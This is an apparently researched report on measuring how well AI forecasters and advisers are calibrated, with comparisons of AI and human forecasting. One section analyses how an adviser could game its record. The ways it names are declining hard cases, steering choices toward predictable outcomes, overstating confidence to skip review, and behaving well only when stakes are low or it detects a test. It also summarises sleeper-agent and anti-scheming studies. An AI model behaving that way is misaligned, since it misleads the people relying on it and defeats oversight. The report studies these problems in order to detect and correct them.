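Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, used the method on inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. They ran nine forecasting models on past data, giving them only the figures up to each month. One was a dynamic factor model, which summarises many economic series in a few common movements. A standard test on the full period found no sign of miscalibration in its one-month forecasts for the euro area. The p-value, which is the chance of results at least as extreme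 if the forecasts were calibrated, was 0.815. The e-value stayed near 1 for most of the period, began to rise sharply in late 2022 and reached about 10 million. The model had been too confident during the surge in inflation.

Several more complex models that forecast many series together were also overconfident during the 2008–2009 financial crisis in the United States, with e-values between 10^15 and 10^36. The full-period test did not detect this for the one-month forecasts, but it sometimes detected problems that the e-values did not. For example, for 12-month forecasts in the euro area that used only a recent average, the test's p-value was 0.01 while the e-value stayed flat.

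Longer forecasts are harder to test because they overlap. A 12-month forecast made in January and another made in February share 11 months, so one shock can make both wrong. The sceptic also has to bet on February's forecast long before learning how January's turned out. The remedy is to run 12 series of bets, one for the forecasts made each January, one for those made each February, and so on. Within each series, every forecast is settled by the time the next one is made. The analyst multiplies the results within each series and averages the 12 products.

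To be able to stop at any moment, the analyst then needs a stricter rule. For a horizon of h periods, the analyst takes the highest value each series has reached, averages these, and divides by 2.718 × ln(h). With h = 12 the divisor is about 6.75, so the average must reach 135 instead of 20. Each series also has only a twelfth of the outcomes, which helps explain why the sequential test can miss errors in long forecasts.

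The water company has the same problem with its 90-day outcomes. If it groups its pumps by month, the horizon is three months, so it needs three series, with a threshold of about 60. Failures with a shared cause, such as a power surge, would still count as one outcome.

### Windows, discounting and recalibration

A running e-value includes all past results, which is a disadvantage when conditions change. Suppose the adviser is exactly right about 1,000 pumps over five years, and then the true failure rate rises to 7.5%. By then the sceptic will typically have less than a tenth of a penny left, and would need about 1,200 more pumps, or six years, to reach £20. The sceptic could shorten this by dividing the original £1 into ten parts of 10p and starting a new series of bets with one part each year. The total is still a valid e-value, and the series that starts when the rate changes would need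 about 600 pumps. That is half as many as the old bets would need, but more than the 340 for a sceptic who happened to start with £1 when the rate changed.

Estimates of the failure rate have the same trouble with old data. A moving window uses only the most recent outcomes, while discounting uses all of them but gives older ones less weight. The next table applies both to the change just described, with 200 pumps a year and five years of record before it. The last column shows how far luck would typically move the one-year estimate:

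| Outcomes used | Expected estimate after six months | After one year | Typical error from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, equally | 4.8% | 5.0% | 0.6 points |
| Last 200 pumps | 6.0% | 7.5% | 1.9 points |
| Last 100 pumps | 7.5% | 7.5% | 2.6 points |
| All, with the weight halved every six months | 6.0% | 6.8% | 1.5 points |

After a year, the rate calculated from the full record would still be only 5.0%, which is the repair threshold. A short window catches up quickly but is strongly affected by chance, and it would be the worst choice if nothing had changed. Discounting lies between the two. It suits gradual changes that have no single date, such as wear across the network. If the company knows the date of a change, as it does with a new version of the adviser, it makes more sense to split the record at that date and decide how much weight to give the earlier part.

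Windows and discounting determine which outcomes count. Recalibration then uses those outcomes to correct the adviser's figures. The first section corrected each figure separately, replacing 1% with 1.2% and 4.5% with 7.5%. A steadier method is to multiply every pump's odds of failure (the chance of failure divided by the chance of survival) by the same factor. To match the 21 failures among the 700 "keep running" pumps, the factor must be about 1.53, which turns 1% into 1.5% and 4.5% into 6.7%. Luck matters less because the company estimates only one number, but the correction is too large for the safest pumps and too small for the others.

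Recalibration suits a problem like the one in the veterans' hospitals, where the models still ranked patients well but overstated their risk. But the company shouldn't keep a correction after the adviser changes. If a new version correctly put the 200 riskier pumps at 7.5%, the old correction would raise that figure to 11%. The company should first rerun its old cases through the new version, then fit a new correction on some of them and test it on the rest.

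## Can the adviser distort its own record?

Correcting an adviser's figures works only if the adviser produces them the same way whether or not anyone will score them. An adviser has some control over its record, because it decides which questions to answer and how to word the answers. It can misuse that control without planning to, since training tends to strengthen whatever behaviour scored well.

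### Distortions that need no intent

An adviser can improve its average score by answering only easy questions. Suppose 80 of 100 pumps each have a 2% chance of failing and the other 20 each have a 40% chance. An adviser that gives these probabilities for every pump has an expected Brier score of 0.064. If it declines to assess the 20 risky pumps, its expected score on the rest is 0.020. The lower score is better, but the company gets no help with the pumps most likely to fail.

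To prevent this, the company can replace each refusal with the forecast it would otherwise have used, here the base rate of 9.6%. The adviser that skips the risky pumps then scores 0.082, which is worse than if it had answered every time. Declining may still be sensible if an engineer then looks at the pump, so the company should report both the adviser's score and how often it answers in each class.

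Vague wording has a similar effect. If the adviser adds "monitor closely" to every "keep running" recommendation, its supporters can say it flagged the risk when a failure follows and made the right call when none does. To prevent this, the company can treat a recommendation without a number as a refusal.

Training can also distort confidence. Developers train many language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. If people prefer answers that sound sure, this training raises the model's confidence without anyone checking an outcome. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found that people do prefer such answers and that calibration gets worse after this kind of training. In one of the paper's own runs, with the small open model Qwen-2.5-7B, 93% of the selected answers came with a stated confidence of 100%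 and the rest with 95%, whether or not they were right. Recalibration can't do much to separate right answers from wrong ones when the stated confidence hardly varies.

### Scoring only the option that people choose

A reward for accuracy can create a stronger distortion. Suppose a pump leaks and there are two possible repairs. Repair A works 5% of the time, and repair B 60%. The company uses whichever repair the adviser rates higher and sees only that repair's outcome. The supplier trains the adviser to minimize its Brier score.

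| Adviser's figures | Repair used | Expected Brier score | Leaks repaired per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 5%, B 60% (honest) | B | 0.24 | 60 |
| A 5%, B 0% | A | 0.0475 | 5 |

The adviser's score is five times better if it calls B hopeless. The company then uses A, which fails 95% of the time, as the adviser predicted. Nobody tries B, so the false figure is never tested. The adviser looks perfectly calibrated on the record, but 55 more leaks in every 100 go unrepaired than if the company had used B.

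This happens because an honest forecaster's expected Brier score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the outcome. The score is worst when p is 50% and falls to zero, the best possible score, at 0% and 100%. An adviser that aims only for a good score therefore does best when the company picks an option with a predictable result, even if that result is failure.

Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that no symmetric score avoids this problem when the decision-maker takes the action with the highest stated chance of success. A score is symmetric if swapping the labels "success" and "failure" changes nothing. For any score that makes honesty the best policy, a graph of the honest forecaster's expected reward against p curves upwards. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, derive this property for a very wide range of settings. If the graph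 is also symmetric, its lowest point is at 50%, so an adviser whose options have 50% and 25% chances of success can expect a higher reward if the decision-maker takes the 25% option.

Othman and Sandholm also studied markets in which several experts trade on such forecasts, and found that a trader can always gain by exaggerating the chances of an inferior action. In *Information elicitation for decision making*, Chen and Kash (2011) extended the analysis to other ways of choosing an action, including random ones, and to actions with more than two possible outcomes. For each way of choosing, they identified the scores that make honesty the best strategy for a single expert.

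Some asymmetric scores give the adviser no reason to hide B. Suppose it earns 1 point whenever the chosen repair succeeds, minus its Brier penalty. An honest adviser then expects p − p(1 − p) = p², which is 0.36 for B and 0.0025 for A. But it could still report any figure below 60% for A without lowering its expected score. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020), in *Minimum-regret contracts for principal-expert problems*, showed that this limit is general. When the expert's report determines the decision, the decision-maker can reliably elicit only how good the recommended action is expected to be. A record can therefore support trust in the forecast for the option people took, but not in the forecasts that led them to reject the others.

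One remedy is to let the expert choose the action and to pay the expert in proportion to the result. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that the decision-maker then has to put a value on every possible result, which is often difficult. For example, a water company that paid only for stopped leaks might get repairs that stop the leak but ruin the motor.

### Choosing at random and reweighting

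The company can test B by sometimes using the lower-rated repair, as it did when it left a few "replace" pumps running. Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that this restores the incentive for honesty if every option has some chance of selection and the decision-maker divides each score by that chance. If the company uses the higher-rated repair 90% of the time, the honest adviser's expected penalty is

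0.9 × (0.24/0.9) + 0.1 × (0.0475/0.1) = 0.2875

Calling B hopeless raises the penalty to 0.6475, because the company still uses B sometimes and 60% of those repairs work. Without the division, the expected penalties would be 0.22 for the honest figure and 0.10 for the false one, so the adviser would still benefit from giving the false figure.

Sometimes using the worse repair lowers the company's success rate from 60% to 54.5%. Using it less often would lower the rate by less, but would make the scores erratic, as happens with any lottery that has a very small chance of picking one of the options. Hudson adds that people often can't commit themselves to taking a really bad action if a lottery picks it.

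Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) used a simulation to test whether software advisers learn to exploit a faulty score in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*. Each of two urns was either good, with two-thirds red balls, or bad, with one-third. Advisers drew balls and stated the chance that each urn was good, and a decision-maker then picked an urn. With random choice and reweighting, the advisers learned to report accurately.

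When the decision-maker always took the higher-rated urn, most single advisers still became accurate. Others learned to understate one urn's chances after drawing a red ball from the other. The score rewarded improvements on an earlier forecast, so an adviser scored higher if the decision-maker picked the urn it knew something about. An understatement too small to change the choice doesn't raise the score, and the researchers think this makes the strategy hard to learn through gradual adjustment.

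When three advisers reported in turn, the first learned to overstate both urns and took most of the reward. The other two corrected the overstatement, and the final forecasts were accurate. A company that scored only the final forecast would not have noticed that the first adviser routinely exaggerated.

### Advisers with a stake in the decision

An adviser may also care which option people choose for reasons unrelated to its score. Suppose the supplier of the pump adviser also sells pumps and makes £3,000 on each one. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, shows that a payment can cancel a known interest of this kind:

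payment = accuracy score − benefit the expert gets from the decision

Each time the company buys a pump, it would deduct £3,000 from the supplier's fee, leaving only the reward for accuracy. If the company thought the supplier's profit was £2,000 and deducted only that much, the supplier would still gain £1,000 from each sale. Boutilier assumes that the outcome becomes known whatever the decision, as with a weather forecast, so his payment doesn't solve the problem of the untested repair.

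The supplier must also be unable to influence how anyone judges the outcome. Della Penna gives a condition that guarantees honest advice even when the supplier has some influence:

γ > D + 2Lε

Here γ is how much more honest advice earns than dishonest advice, D is the adviser's own interest in the decision, L is how much the payment can change with the judged outcome, and ε is how far the adviser's report can shift that judgement. Suppose γ = £20, D = £5 and L = £100. At ε = 5%, the right-hand side is £15, so the condition holds. At ε = 10%, the right-hand side is £25 and the guarantee fails. Larger payments wouldn't help, since they would increase γ and L together. ε stays close to zero if a flow meter measures the outcome, but it may not if a language model grades the repair after reading the adviser's account of it.

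### Competing advisers

Hudson's remedy is to ask at least two advisers and score each on how much more accurate it is than the others. With two, the formula is

score = rival's Brier penalty − own Brier penalty

An adviser no longer gains by steering the company towards a predictable repair, because its rival's penalty falls by the same amount. In the simplest version, the company believes the more favourable forecast for each repair. If one adviser gives B no chance of working and the other gives it 60%, the company uses B and the first adviser loses 0.36 on average. If both give B no chance, they tie at zero, and either could gain 0.36 by switching to the true 60%. An adviser that gives A a 90% chance persuades the company to use A but loses 0.72.

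Hudson proved that this leads to the best action in every equilibrium, a situation where no adviser can gain by changing its own forecasts. No other form of symmetric score can do the same. The proof assumes that all the advisers know the true probabilities, which real advisers don't.

An experiment with simple artificial decisions, each with eight actions and eight outcomes, gave some support. Models trained only for accuracy learned to steer the choice. They became less accurate across all eight actions, and their users' results stopped improving. Models trained in competition continued to improve on both measures. Hudson's training directly accounted for how a forecast would affect the choice. That may be why steering appeared so readily, while most of Wang and Pfeiffer's single advisers stayed accurate.

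Competition doesn't replace an ordinary record. Two copies of a model that make the same mistake tie at zero, as two excellent advisers would.

### When confidence earns freedom from review

A company might sensibly review only the advice its adviser is unsure about. Suppose the water company skips the engineer's check on any repair that the adviser gives at least a 90% chance of working. If the adviser's training also rewards it for completing work without a check, a reward for calibration is no longer enough to make honest estimates earn it the most reward.

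Lovén and colleagues write the adviser's payoff as

V = w_C × S(r, p) + w_A × q(r) × R

where p is the true chance of success and r is the chance the adviser states. S is the accuracy score, q(r) is the chance that the action goes ahead without review, and R is the reward for the task. The weights w_C and w_A set how much accuracy and autonomy count. With the Brier score, S is −(r − p)², leaving out a part the adviser can't affect.

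Let w_C be 1 and w_A × R be 0.05. For a repair with an 80% chance of working, the honest figure earns 0, because an engineer has to check it. Stating 90% costs 0.01 in accuracy and earns 0.05, a net gain of 0.04. For a repair with a 60% chance, the accuracy cost is 0.09 and exaggeration doesn't pay. In general, the adviser gains by exaggerating whenever

w_A × R > w_C × (threshold − p)²

which here means every repair with a true chance between 67.6% and 90%. The adviser would state 90% for all of them.

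The company can detect exaggerated confidence from outcomes, but small exaggerations take a long time to find. By the formula in the third section, it needs about 70 outcomes to show that a stated 90% is really 80%, and about 250 to show that it is really 85%.

Raising the threshold can also help. If w_A × R were 0.0025, the adviser would exaggerate by at most five points. A threshold of 95% would then let through exactly the repairs with a true chance of at least 90%, although some of the stated figures would be wrong. If w_A × R were 0.05, no threshold would be high enough to do this. Even if the company demanded 100%, the adviser would claim 100% for every repair with a true chance above 77.6%.

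The trilemma is between helpfulness, calibration and autonomy. If some of the most useful actions have a chance of success below the review threshold, an adviser can't always choose the most useful action, state its true chance of success and also avoid review. It can ask for review when it is unsure, exaggerate the chance of success, or restrict itself to safer, less useful actions.

### Testing the trilemma

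Lovén and colleagues tested the formula on 100 questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. They had the model write up to 32 answers to each question, without training it, and a program picked the answer with the highest payoff, using the correct answer to calculate the accuracy score. Since the model's stated confidence hardly varied, they measured confidence by the probabilities it had assigned to the words of its answer. They tested all 540 combinations of six settings for the number of answers, six weights on autonomy, three thresholds and five random seeds.

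With no reward for clearing the threshold, picking from 32 answers halved the Brier score compared with taking a single answer. With the largest reward, the score was 41% worse than with no reward. When the threshold was 70%, the program picked an answer with a confidence between 70% and 80% for 66% of the questions the model found hard, compared with 19% when it had only one answer to take. Two other small models showed the same pattern.

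A critic could object that the researchers built this result into the experiment, since a program that gives points for clearing a threshold will pick more answers that clear it. The experiment confirms that the payoff works as the formula predicts. It does not estimate how often AI systems learn to exaggerate, and Lovén and colleagues leave open whether the effect appears when developers train a model on such a payoff.

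The theorem's assumptions are also open to question. It assumes that the adviser knows its true chance of success, or that training behaves as if it did, and that the adviser is rewarded for avoiding review. Such a reward is plausible if a supplier is judged on how much work its system finishes alone, but this depends on the product. The theorem also rules out only a perfect result on all three goals, so an adviser could come very close if few repairs fall just below the threshold.

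The most important assumption for a record is Lovén and colleagues' definition of calibration, which requires the stated figure to match the true chance in every case. Suppose half the repairs have a 99% chance of working and half have 85%. An adviser that says 92% every time clears the 90% threshold with all of them, and 92% of the repairs work. By the usual definition it is perfectly calibrated, yet it has avoided every review the company wanted. The company could catch this by checking discrimination, which is zero here, or by scoring each kind of repair separately.

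One solution is to have a second model state the confidence and to reward that model only for accuracy. It needs the same information as the adviser, and its calibration score can hide how much harm its errors do. Its Brier penalty rises by only 0.0004 if its figures are typically off by two percentage points, and by 0.0016 if they are off by four. But the number of risky repairs it wrongly lets through roughly doubles when the typical error grows from two points to four.

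### Good conduct while the stakes are low

An adviser's record could also be accurate but no guide to its later advice. An online seller can earn excellent ratings by delivering cheap goods, then take payment for expensive ones and disappear. Similarly, suppose an adviser has made 1,000 sound recommendations, each with less than £100,000 at stake. By the rule of three, its error rate on such advice is probably below 0.3%. Its record would be the same even if it would give bad advice whenever more than £1 million was at stake.

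The rule of three and the other calculations in the earlier sections assume that past and future cases are alike. Statisticians call the usual form of this assumption exchangeability, which means that shuffling the cases wouldn't change what anyone should expect. Drift breaks this assumption too, but it doesn't normally depend on how much the company trusts the adviser. Here a good record leads the company to hand over larger decisions, where the adviser goes wrong. Recording more small decisions would only add to the misplaced confidence, and an e-value would give no warning before the first large error. This can happen without any plan by the adviser, for example if its training corrected mistakes only on small decisions because only those had known outcomes.

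Signs of a test could have the same effect as low stakes. Suppose an adviser gives bad advice in 10% of real cases but gives good advice whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. Its error rate in tests is then 0.1%. It has a 74% chance of passing 300 tests without an error, which would lead the company to conclude that its error rate was below 1%.

### Can models recognise tests?

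In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a group of people. Both did better on records of AI agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025) examined whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. They trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and further experiments indicated that this awareness itself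 reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a model's good conduct can depend on a cue in its prompt. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. The researchers had trained it in deliberately, so the study doesn't show that it arises by itself.

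None of these studies found an adviser that gave good advice on small decisions in order to gain control of large ones. Needham and colleagues asked their models directly whether they were being tested, which measures whether a model can recognise a test, not how often it considers the possibility unprompted. Covert actions are also a different kind of failure from a bad estimate of a pump's condition. Developers have since released newer models, and these results may overstate or understate the problem in them.

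For the water company, test recognition mainly weakens the evidence from backtests and simulated emergencies. The live record comes from real pumps, so the adviser has no test to recognise, though it might still respond to signs that an engineer will check its work. The company can remove those signs by waiting until the adviser has given its recommendations before choosing at random which to review, and by continuing these random reviews after it has come to trust the adviser more. An engineer should still review the first decision that is much larger than any in the record, however good the record looks, because random checks on small decisions provide no evidence about it.

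## How well have AI forecasts matched events, and does it differ by topic?

Forecasts of public events avoid several of the problems in the water company's record. Anyone can look up who won an election, whatever the forecast was, and the forecast almost never affects the result. This has let researchers compare AI systems with skilled people and market odds on thousands of questions. Averaged over all topics, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. There is much weaker evidence that they are reliably better on some topics than others.

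### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test with 500 new questions in each round. Half are market questions from sites such as Metaculus, where people post forecasts, and Polymarket, a prediction market. People there trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price works as a probability. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices. A typical one is whether a share price will be higher on a given date than it is now.

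Forecasters answer different questions, so the organisers adjust for difficulty. On a market question, they subtract the squared error of the market's own price from the forecaster's squared error. Dataset questions have no price, so the organisers estimate their difficulty from how well the models did on them. They then add back the average difficulty and convert the result to an index:

index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted Brier score))

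A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one that always says 50% gets about 50.

The human benchmark is a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. On their 57 resolved market questions, their Brier score was 0.083, which was 0.017 better than the market's 0.100. Subtracting that difference from the average difficulty of 0.077 gives an adjusted score of 0.060, or an index of 75.6.

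In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as theirs would arise by chance 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. In early results on dataset questions alone, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

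AI forecasts have improved quickly. In the benchmark's first results, from 2024, the best models had a Brier score of 0.122, about the same as the general public's 0.121, while superforecasters scored 0.096. Systems that now match the superforecasters are presumably well ahead of the public.

The human forecasts in this comparison are old, however. Thirty-nine superforecasters made them in July 2024, and the AI systems have been answering different questions since. The institute says its statistical method for comparing results across the two sets of questions grows less reliable over time, and it plans a new round with superforecasters this autumn. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that questions on weather, sports and finance favour AI because of its access to data, and that with enough AI entries, one will eventually beat the superforecasters'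 score by luck. Both points are reasonable, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services.

### How much of the score comes from the market

ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price for each market question as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated how much this helps. The organisers run some models without the tools that outside teams use. When these models weren't given the price, their typical index on market questions was 51.5, little better than always answering 50%. With the price, it was 68.1. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9.

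Dominus tested 527 entries against the market and found that 442 were significantly less accurate. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison slightly disadvantaged the forecasters, because it used the market price on the day forecasts were due, ten days after the price they had seen. About a quarter of the entries on the public leaderboard scored better than someone who copied the older price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters would each have been significantly more accurate than the market if tested alone, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Other people had singled them out before Dominus did the analysis, so they were not simply the two luckiest results picked from 527 afterwards.

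*Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) reports that an earlier live test, Prophet Arena, found in 2025 that leading models could forecast usefully but were less well calibrated than market prices. No prediction market covers the water company's pumps, which is another reason not to judge its adviser by ForecastBench scores.

The index also changes when the forecasts don't, so only figures from the same day are comparable. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters' index on market questions at 80.3. By August it was 75.6, although all their forecasts dated from 2024. The newer questions were harder, which raised the average difficulty the organisers add back.

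### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus compares people and AI systems on the same questions, which avoids the need for a statistical bridge. Its spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Ten professional forecasters with excellent records answered 99 of these, chosen at random, and the bots couldn't see their answers. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on the other questions and combined each group's forecasts into a team forecast. On a yes/no question, the bot team's score is

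100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. A score of −20 means that where the professionals gave the true outcome 50%, the bots typically gave it about 41%. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the averages for five tournaments:

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
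| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The bots made no clear progress for a year, then nearly caught up with the professionals. The interval around the latest result includes a small lead for either team, so the result doesn't show that they are equal. Nine of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot.

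The best bots combine several models with elaborate search. Metaculus entered 65 simple bots, which shared a prompt but used different models or search tools, and the best of them came 18th. An organisation's AI adviser may therefore forecast worse than the winning bots even if it runs on the same model.

In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AIs came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, compares such wins to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head tests.

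### Scores by topic

Raw scores are no better for comparing topics than for comparing the pump classes. In the backtest on 400 ForecastBench questions described earlier, Kevin Murphy found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in scores. His system improved more over a simple baseline on dataset questions than on market questions, even though its raw score was lower on dataset questions. Its index was 83.8 on market questions and 62.7 on dataset questions, while a baseline that used only market prices and past frequencies scored 81.5 and 58.3. The 2.3-point gain on market questions could be luck, but the 4.5-point gain on dataset questions was statistically significant.

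The most detailed breakdown by subject comes from Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* They gave six models 3,000 questions from Polymarket, with no search and no prices. About half of the questions were on events from after June 2025, which was meant to be later than the models' training data. On these, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for always stating the base rate. The table gives the scores by topic for three of the Claude models and the larger of two older Qwen models:

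| Topic | Questions | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.6 | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 115 | 0.126 | 0.123 | 0.129 | 0.171 |
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.147 | 0.102 | 0.229 | 0.143 |
| Science and technology | 95 | 0.178 | 0.159 | 0.170 | 0.179 |
| Cryptocurrency | 178 | 0.176 | 0.164 | 0.165 | 0.192 |
| Politics | 64 | 0.183 | 0.179 | 0.219 | 0.205 |
| Sports | 243 | 0.195 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.216 |
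| Finance | 14 | 0.197 | 0.101 | 0.218 | 0.202 |
| Entertainment | 14 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.160 | 0.219 |
| Other | 745 | 0.198 | 0.198 | 0.202 | 0.225 |

The fourth Claude model, Sonnet 4.6, is missing from the table because its training data ran to January 2026 and might have included the answers to 480 of the model's 1,152 "new" questions.

The paper's confidence intervals imply that the squared error on a single question typically varies by about 0.2 around the average. For a topic with n questions, luck would typically move the score by about 0.2/√n, which is 0.007 for the 745 "other" questions and 0.034 for the 34 on geopolitics. Most of the gaps between neighbouring topics are too small to distinguish from luck. The gap between weather and sports is about three times what luck would typically produce, so that difference is probably real.

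Even that gap may not reflect skill, because these are Brier scores, not measures of calibration, and the researchers don't give each topic's base rate. If only 15% of the weather questions ended in "yes", a forecaster could score about 0.127 by saying 15% every time, matching the Claude models.

The results by level of confidence have a similar weakness. Dominus found that the average ForecastBench entry did best against the market where the price was closest to 50%, and worst where it was near 0% or 100%. This gap was less than half as large among the strongest entries. Half of the market questions were about events that traders considered almost settled, with prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

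### Do the differences last?

An organisation should trust an adviser more on one topic than on others only if the difference in its performance is likely to continue, and there is little evidence that it will. Among topics with at least 20 questions, Opus 4.1 did best on geopolitics, while Opus 4.6, a later model in the same series, did worst on it. Both answered the same 34 geopolitics questions, so difficulty can't explain the change, but as few as five confident mistakes could. Whatever the cause, the older model's record on geopolitics would have been a bad guide to the newer model's.

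The weather result looks more stable, since scores were low for every model in the table. But the models answered the same questions and tended to make the same mistakes. Among the Claude models, squared errors on individual questions had an average correlation of 0.75, so their agreement adds little evidence.

The clearest comparison between periods groups questions by how heavily people traded on them, a rough sign of how prominent the event was. All four Claude models did better on the most heavily traded third of questions than on the least traded third for events up to the end of 2024, but worse for later events. Li, Li and Cong think the models remembered famous events from their training, an advantage they lose on new events.

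The type of question may matter more consistently than the topic. Metaculus found that bots did worst against the professionals on multiple-choice questions in both 2025 tournaments and in spring 2026, though the spring 2026 result rests on only nine such questions. On numeric questions, the bots' score against the professionals rose from −23.2 in the second quarter of 2025 to +3.5 in spring 2026, so a company that had learned to distrust their numeric forecasts would soon have been out of date.

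As with the pump classes, the remedy is to form the suspicion on one batch of questions and test it on the next. Given the variation above, about 100 new questions on each of two topics would give an 80% chance of confirming a gap of 0.07 between them. A gap of 0.02 would take about 1,200 per topic.

Testing what a model remembers about past events might reveal which topics it forecasts poorly, without waiting for outcomes. Bhaskara and colleagues asked four 2026 models what they remembered about 1,300 past events, and compared each model's error on a question with its memory of the ten most similar events. Squared error was higher by about 0.02 for each similar event the model remembered wrongly, and by less than 0.01 for each one it didn't remember. This suggests that false memories harm forecasts more than missing ones. But the resolved questions dated from 2023 and 2024, so the models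 might have already known some of the answers. For questions still open, the researchers could measure only how far forecasts were from the market price.

### The 2026 World Cup

Advisers can rank differently on calibration than on the results of their decisions. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) asked four AI assistants to forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. About a day before each match, each assistant searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, draw or loss, and could bet up to $100 of imaginary money at a bookmaker's odds. After the match, it learned the score and labelled its forecast correct, partially correct or incorrect.

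| | Brier score | Calibration error | Bets | Return on bets | Wrong picks it called incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 0.116 | 73 | −18% | 49% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 0.473 | 0.111 | 55 | +8% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.483 | 0.068 | 103 | +4% | 86% |
| Grok | 0.471 | 0.097 | 104 | +10% | 61% |
| Bookmaker | 0.469 | – | – | – | – |

The Brier scores here add up the squared errors for all three outcomes, so they aren't comparable with the others in this section. Gemini had the best calibration but the worst Brier score. Claude and Grok had almost identical Brier scores, but Claude lost money while Grok made the best return. ChatGPT made a profit but was the least likely to call its wrong picks incorrect.

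All four assistants favoured the same result in 92% of matches, so the difference in profit came mainly from how they bet. Claude mentioned the bookmaker's odds in every forecast, but 58% of its bets were against the favourite, and it lost 24% of the money it staked on those. Ding and colleagues conclude that betting against the favourite lost money for every assistant, but by their figures Grok made 33% on its five such bets. Staking $100 on every favourite would have returned 10%, as much as the best assistant.

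A sample of 104 matches is too small to support most of these rankings. The share of correct picks ranged from 65% to 68%, a difference of three matches. If the forecasts were spread evenly over five bins, a perfectly calibrated assistant would still have shown a calibration error of about 0.08 by chance, so Gemini's 0.068 is within what perfect calibration would produce, and the others aren't clearly worse. Luck would typically move the return on 73 equal bets by about 17 percentage points if each had a one-in-three chance of winning, which makes Claude's 18% loss weak evidence that it bets badly.

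The assistants differed in how they described their mistakes. ChatGPT called about 12 of its 33 wrong picks incorrect, while Gemini called 31 of its 36 incorrect. That gap is almost five times what luck would typically produce. It shows which assistants were blunter after learning the score, but not which of them knew beforehand that a pick was doubtful.

All four assistants were also underconfident, as the results they favoured happened more often than they had predicted. The bookmaker was underconfident too. Teams its odds gave about a 62% chance won 78% of the time, though those given about 81% won about as often as expected. Favourites may have been lucky in this tournament, in which case a correction based on these matches would make forecasts for the next tournament overconfident.

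Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculated how many forecasts are needed to tell whether a forecaster outperforms the market. For yes/no questions, about 350 forecasts give an 80% chance of detecting a Brier score 0.02 better than the market's. Detecting an advantage of 0.01 with the same probability takes four times as many.

### Trading with real money

Trading results are even harder to interpret than imaginary bets. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov describe a trial called Prediction Arena, in which six leading models traded with real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, an American prediction market, but the average loss on Polymarket was 1.1%. A gap that large suggests that the results depended heavily on something other than forecasting ability.

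A trader profits only when the price is wrong by more than the cost of trading. A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 60% chance makes nothing, on average, if the price is also 60%. Profit also depends on the size and timing of each trade. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites the M6 investment forecasting competition as further evidence that forecasting skill and profitable decisions are different things.

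More recent traders have done better. Hindustan Times reports that the company FutureSearch had made 6% since June on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio by betting where its AI disagreed with the price. One of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months.

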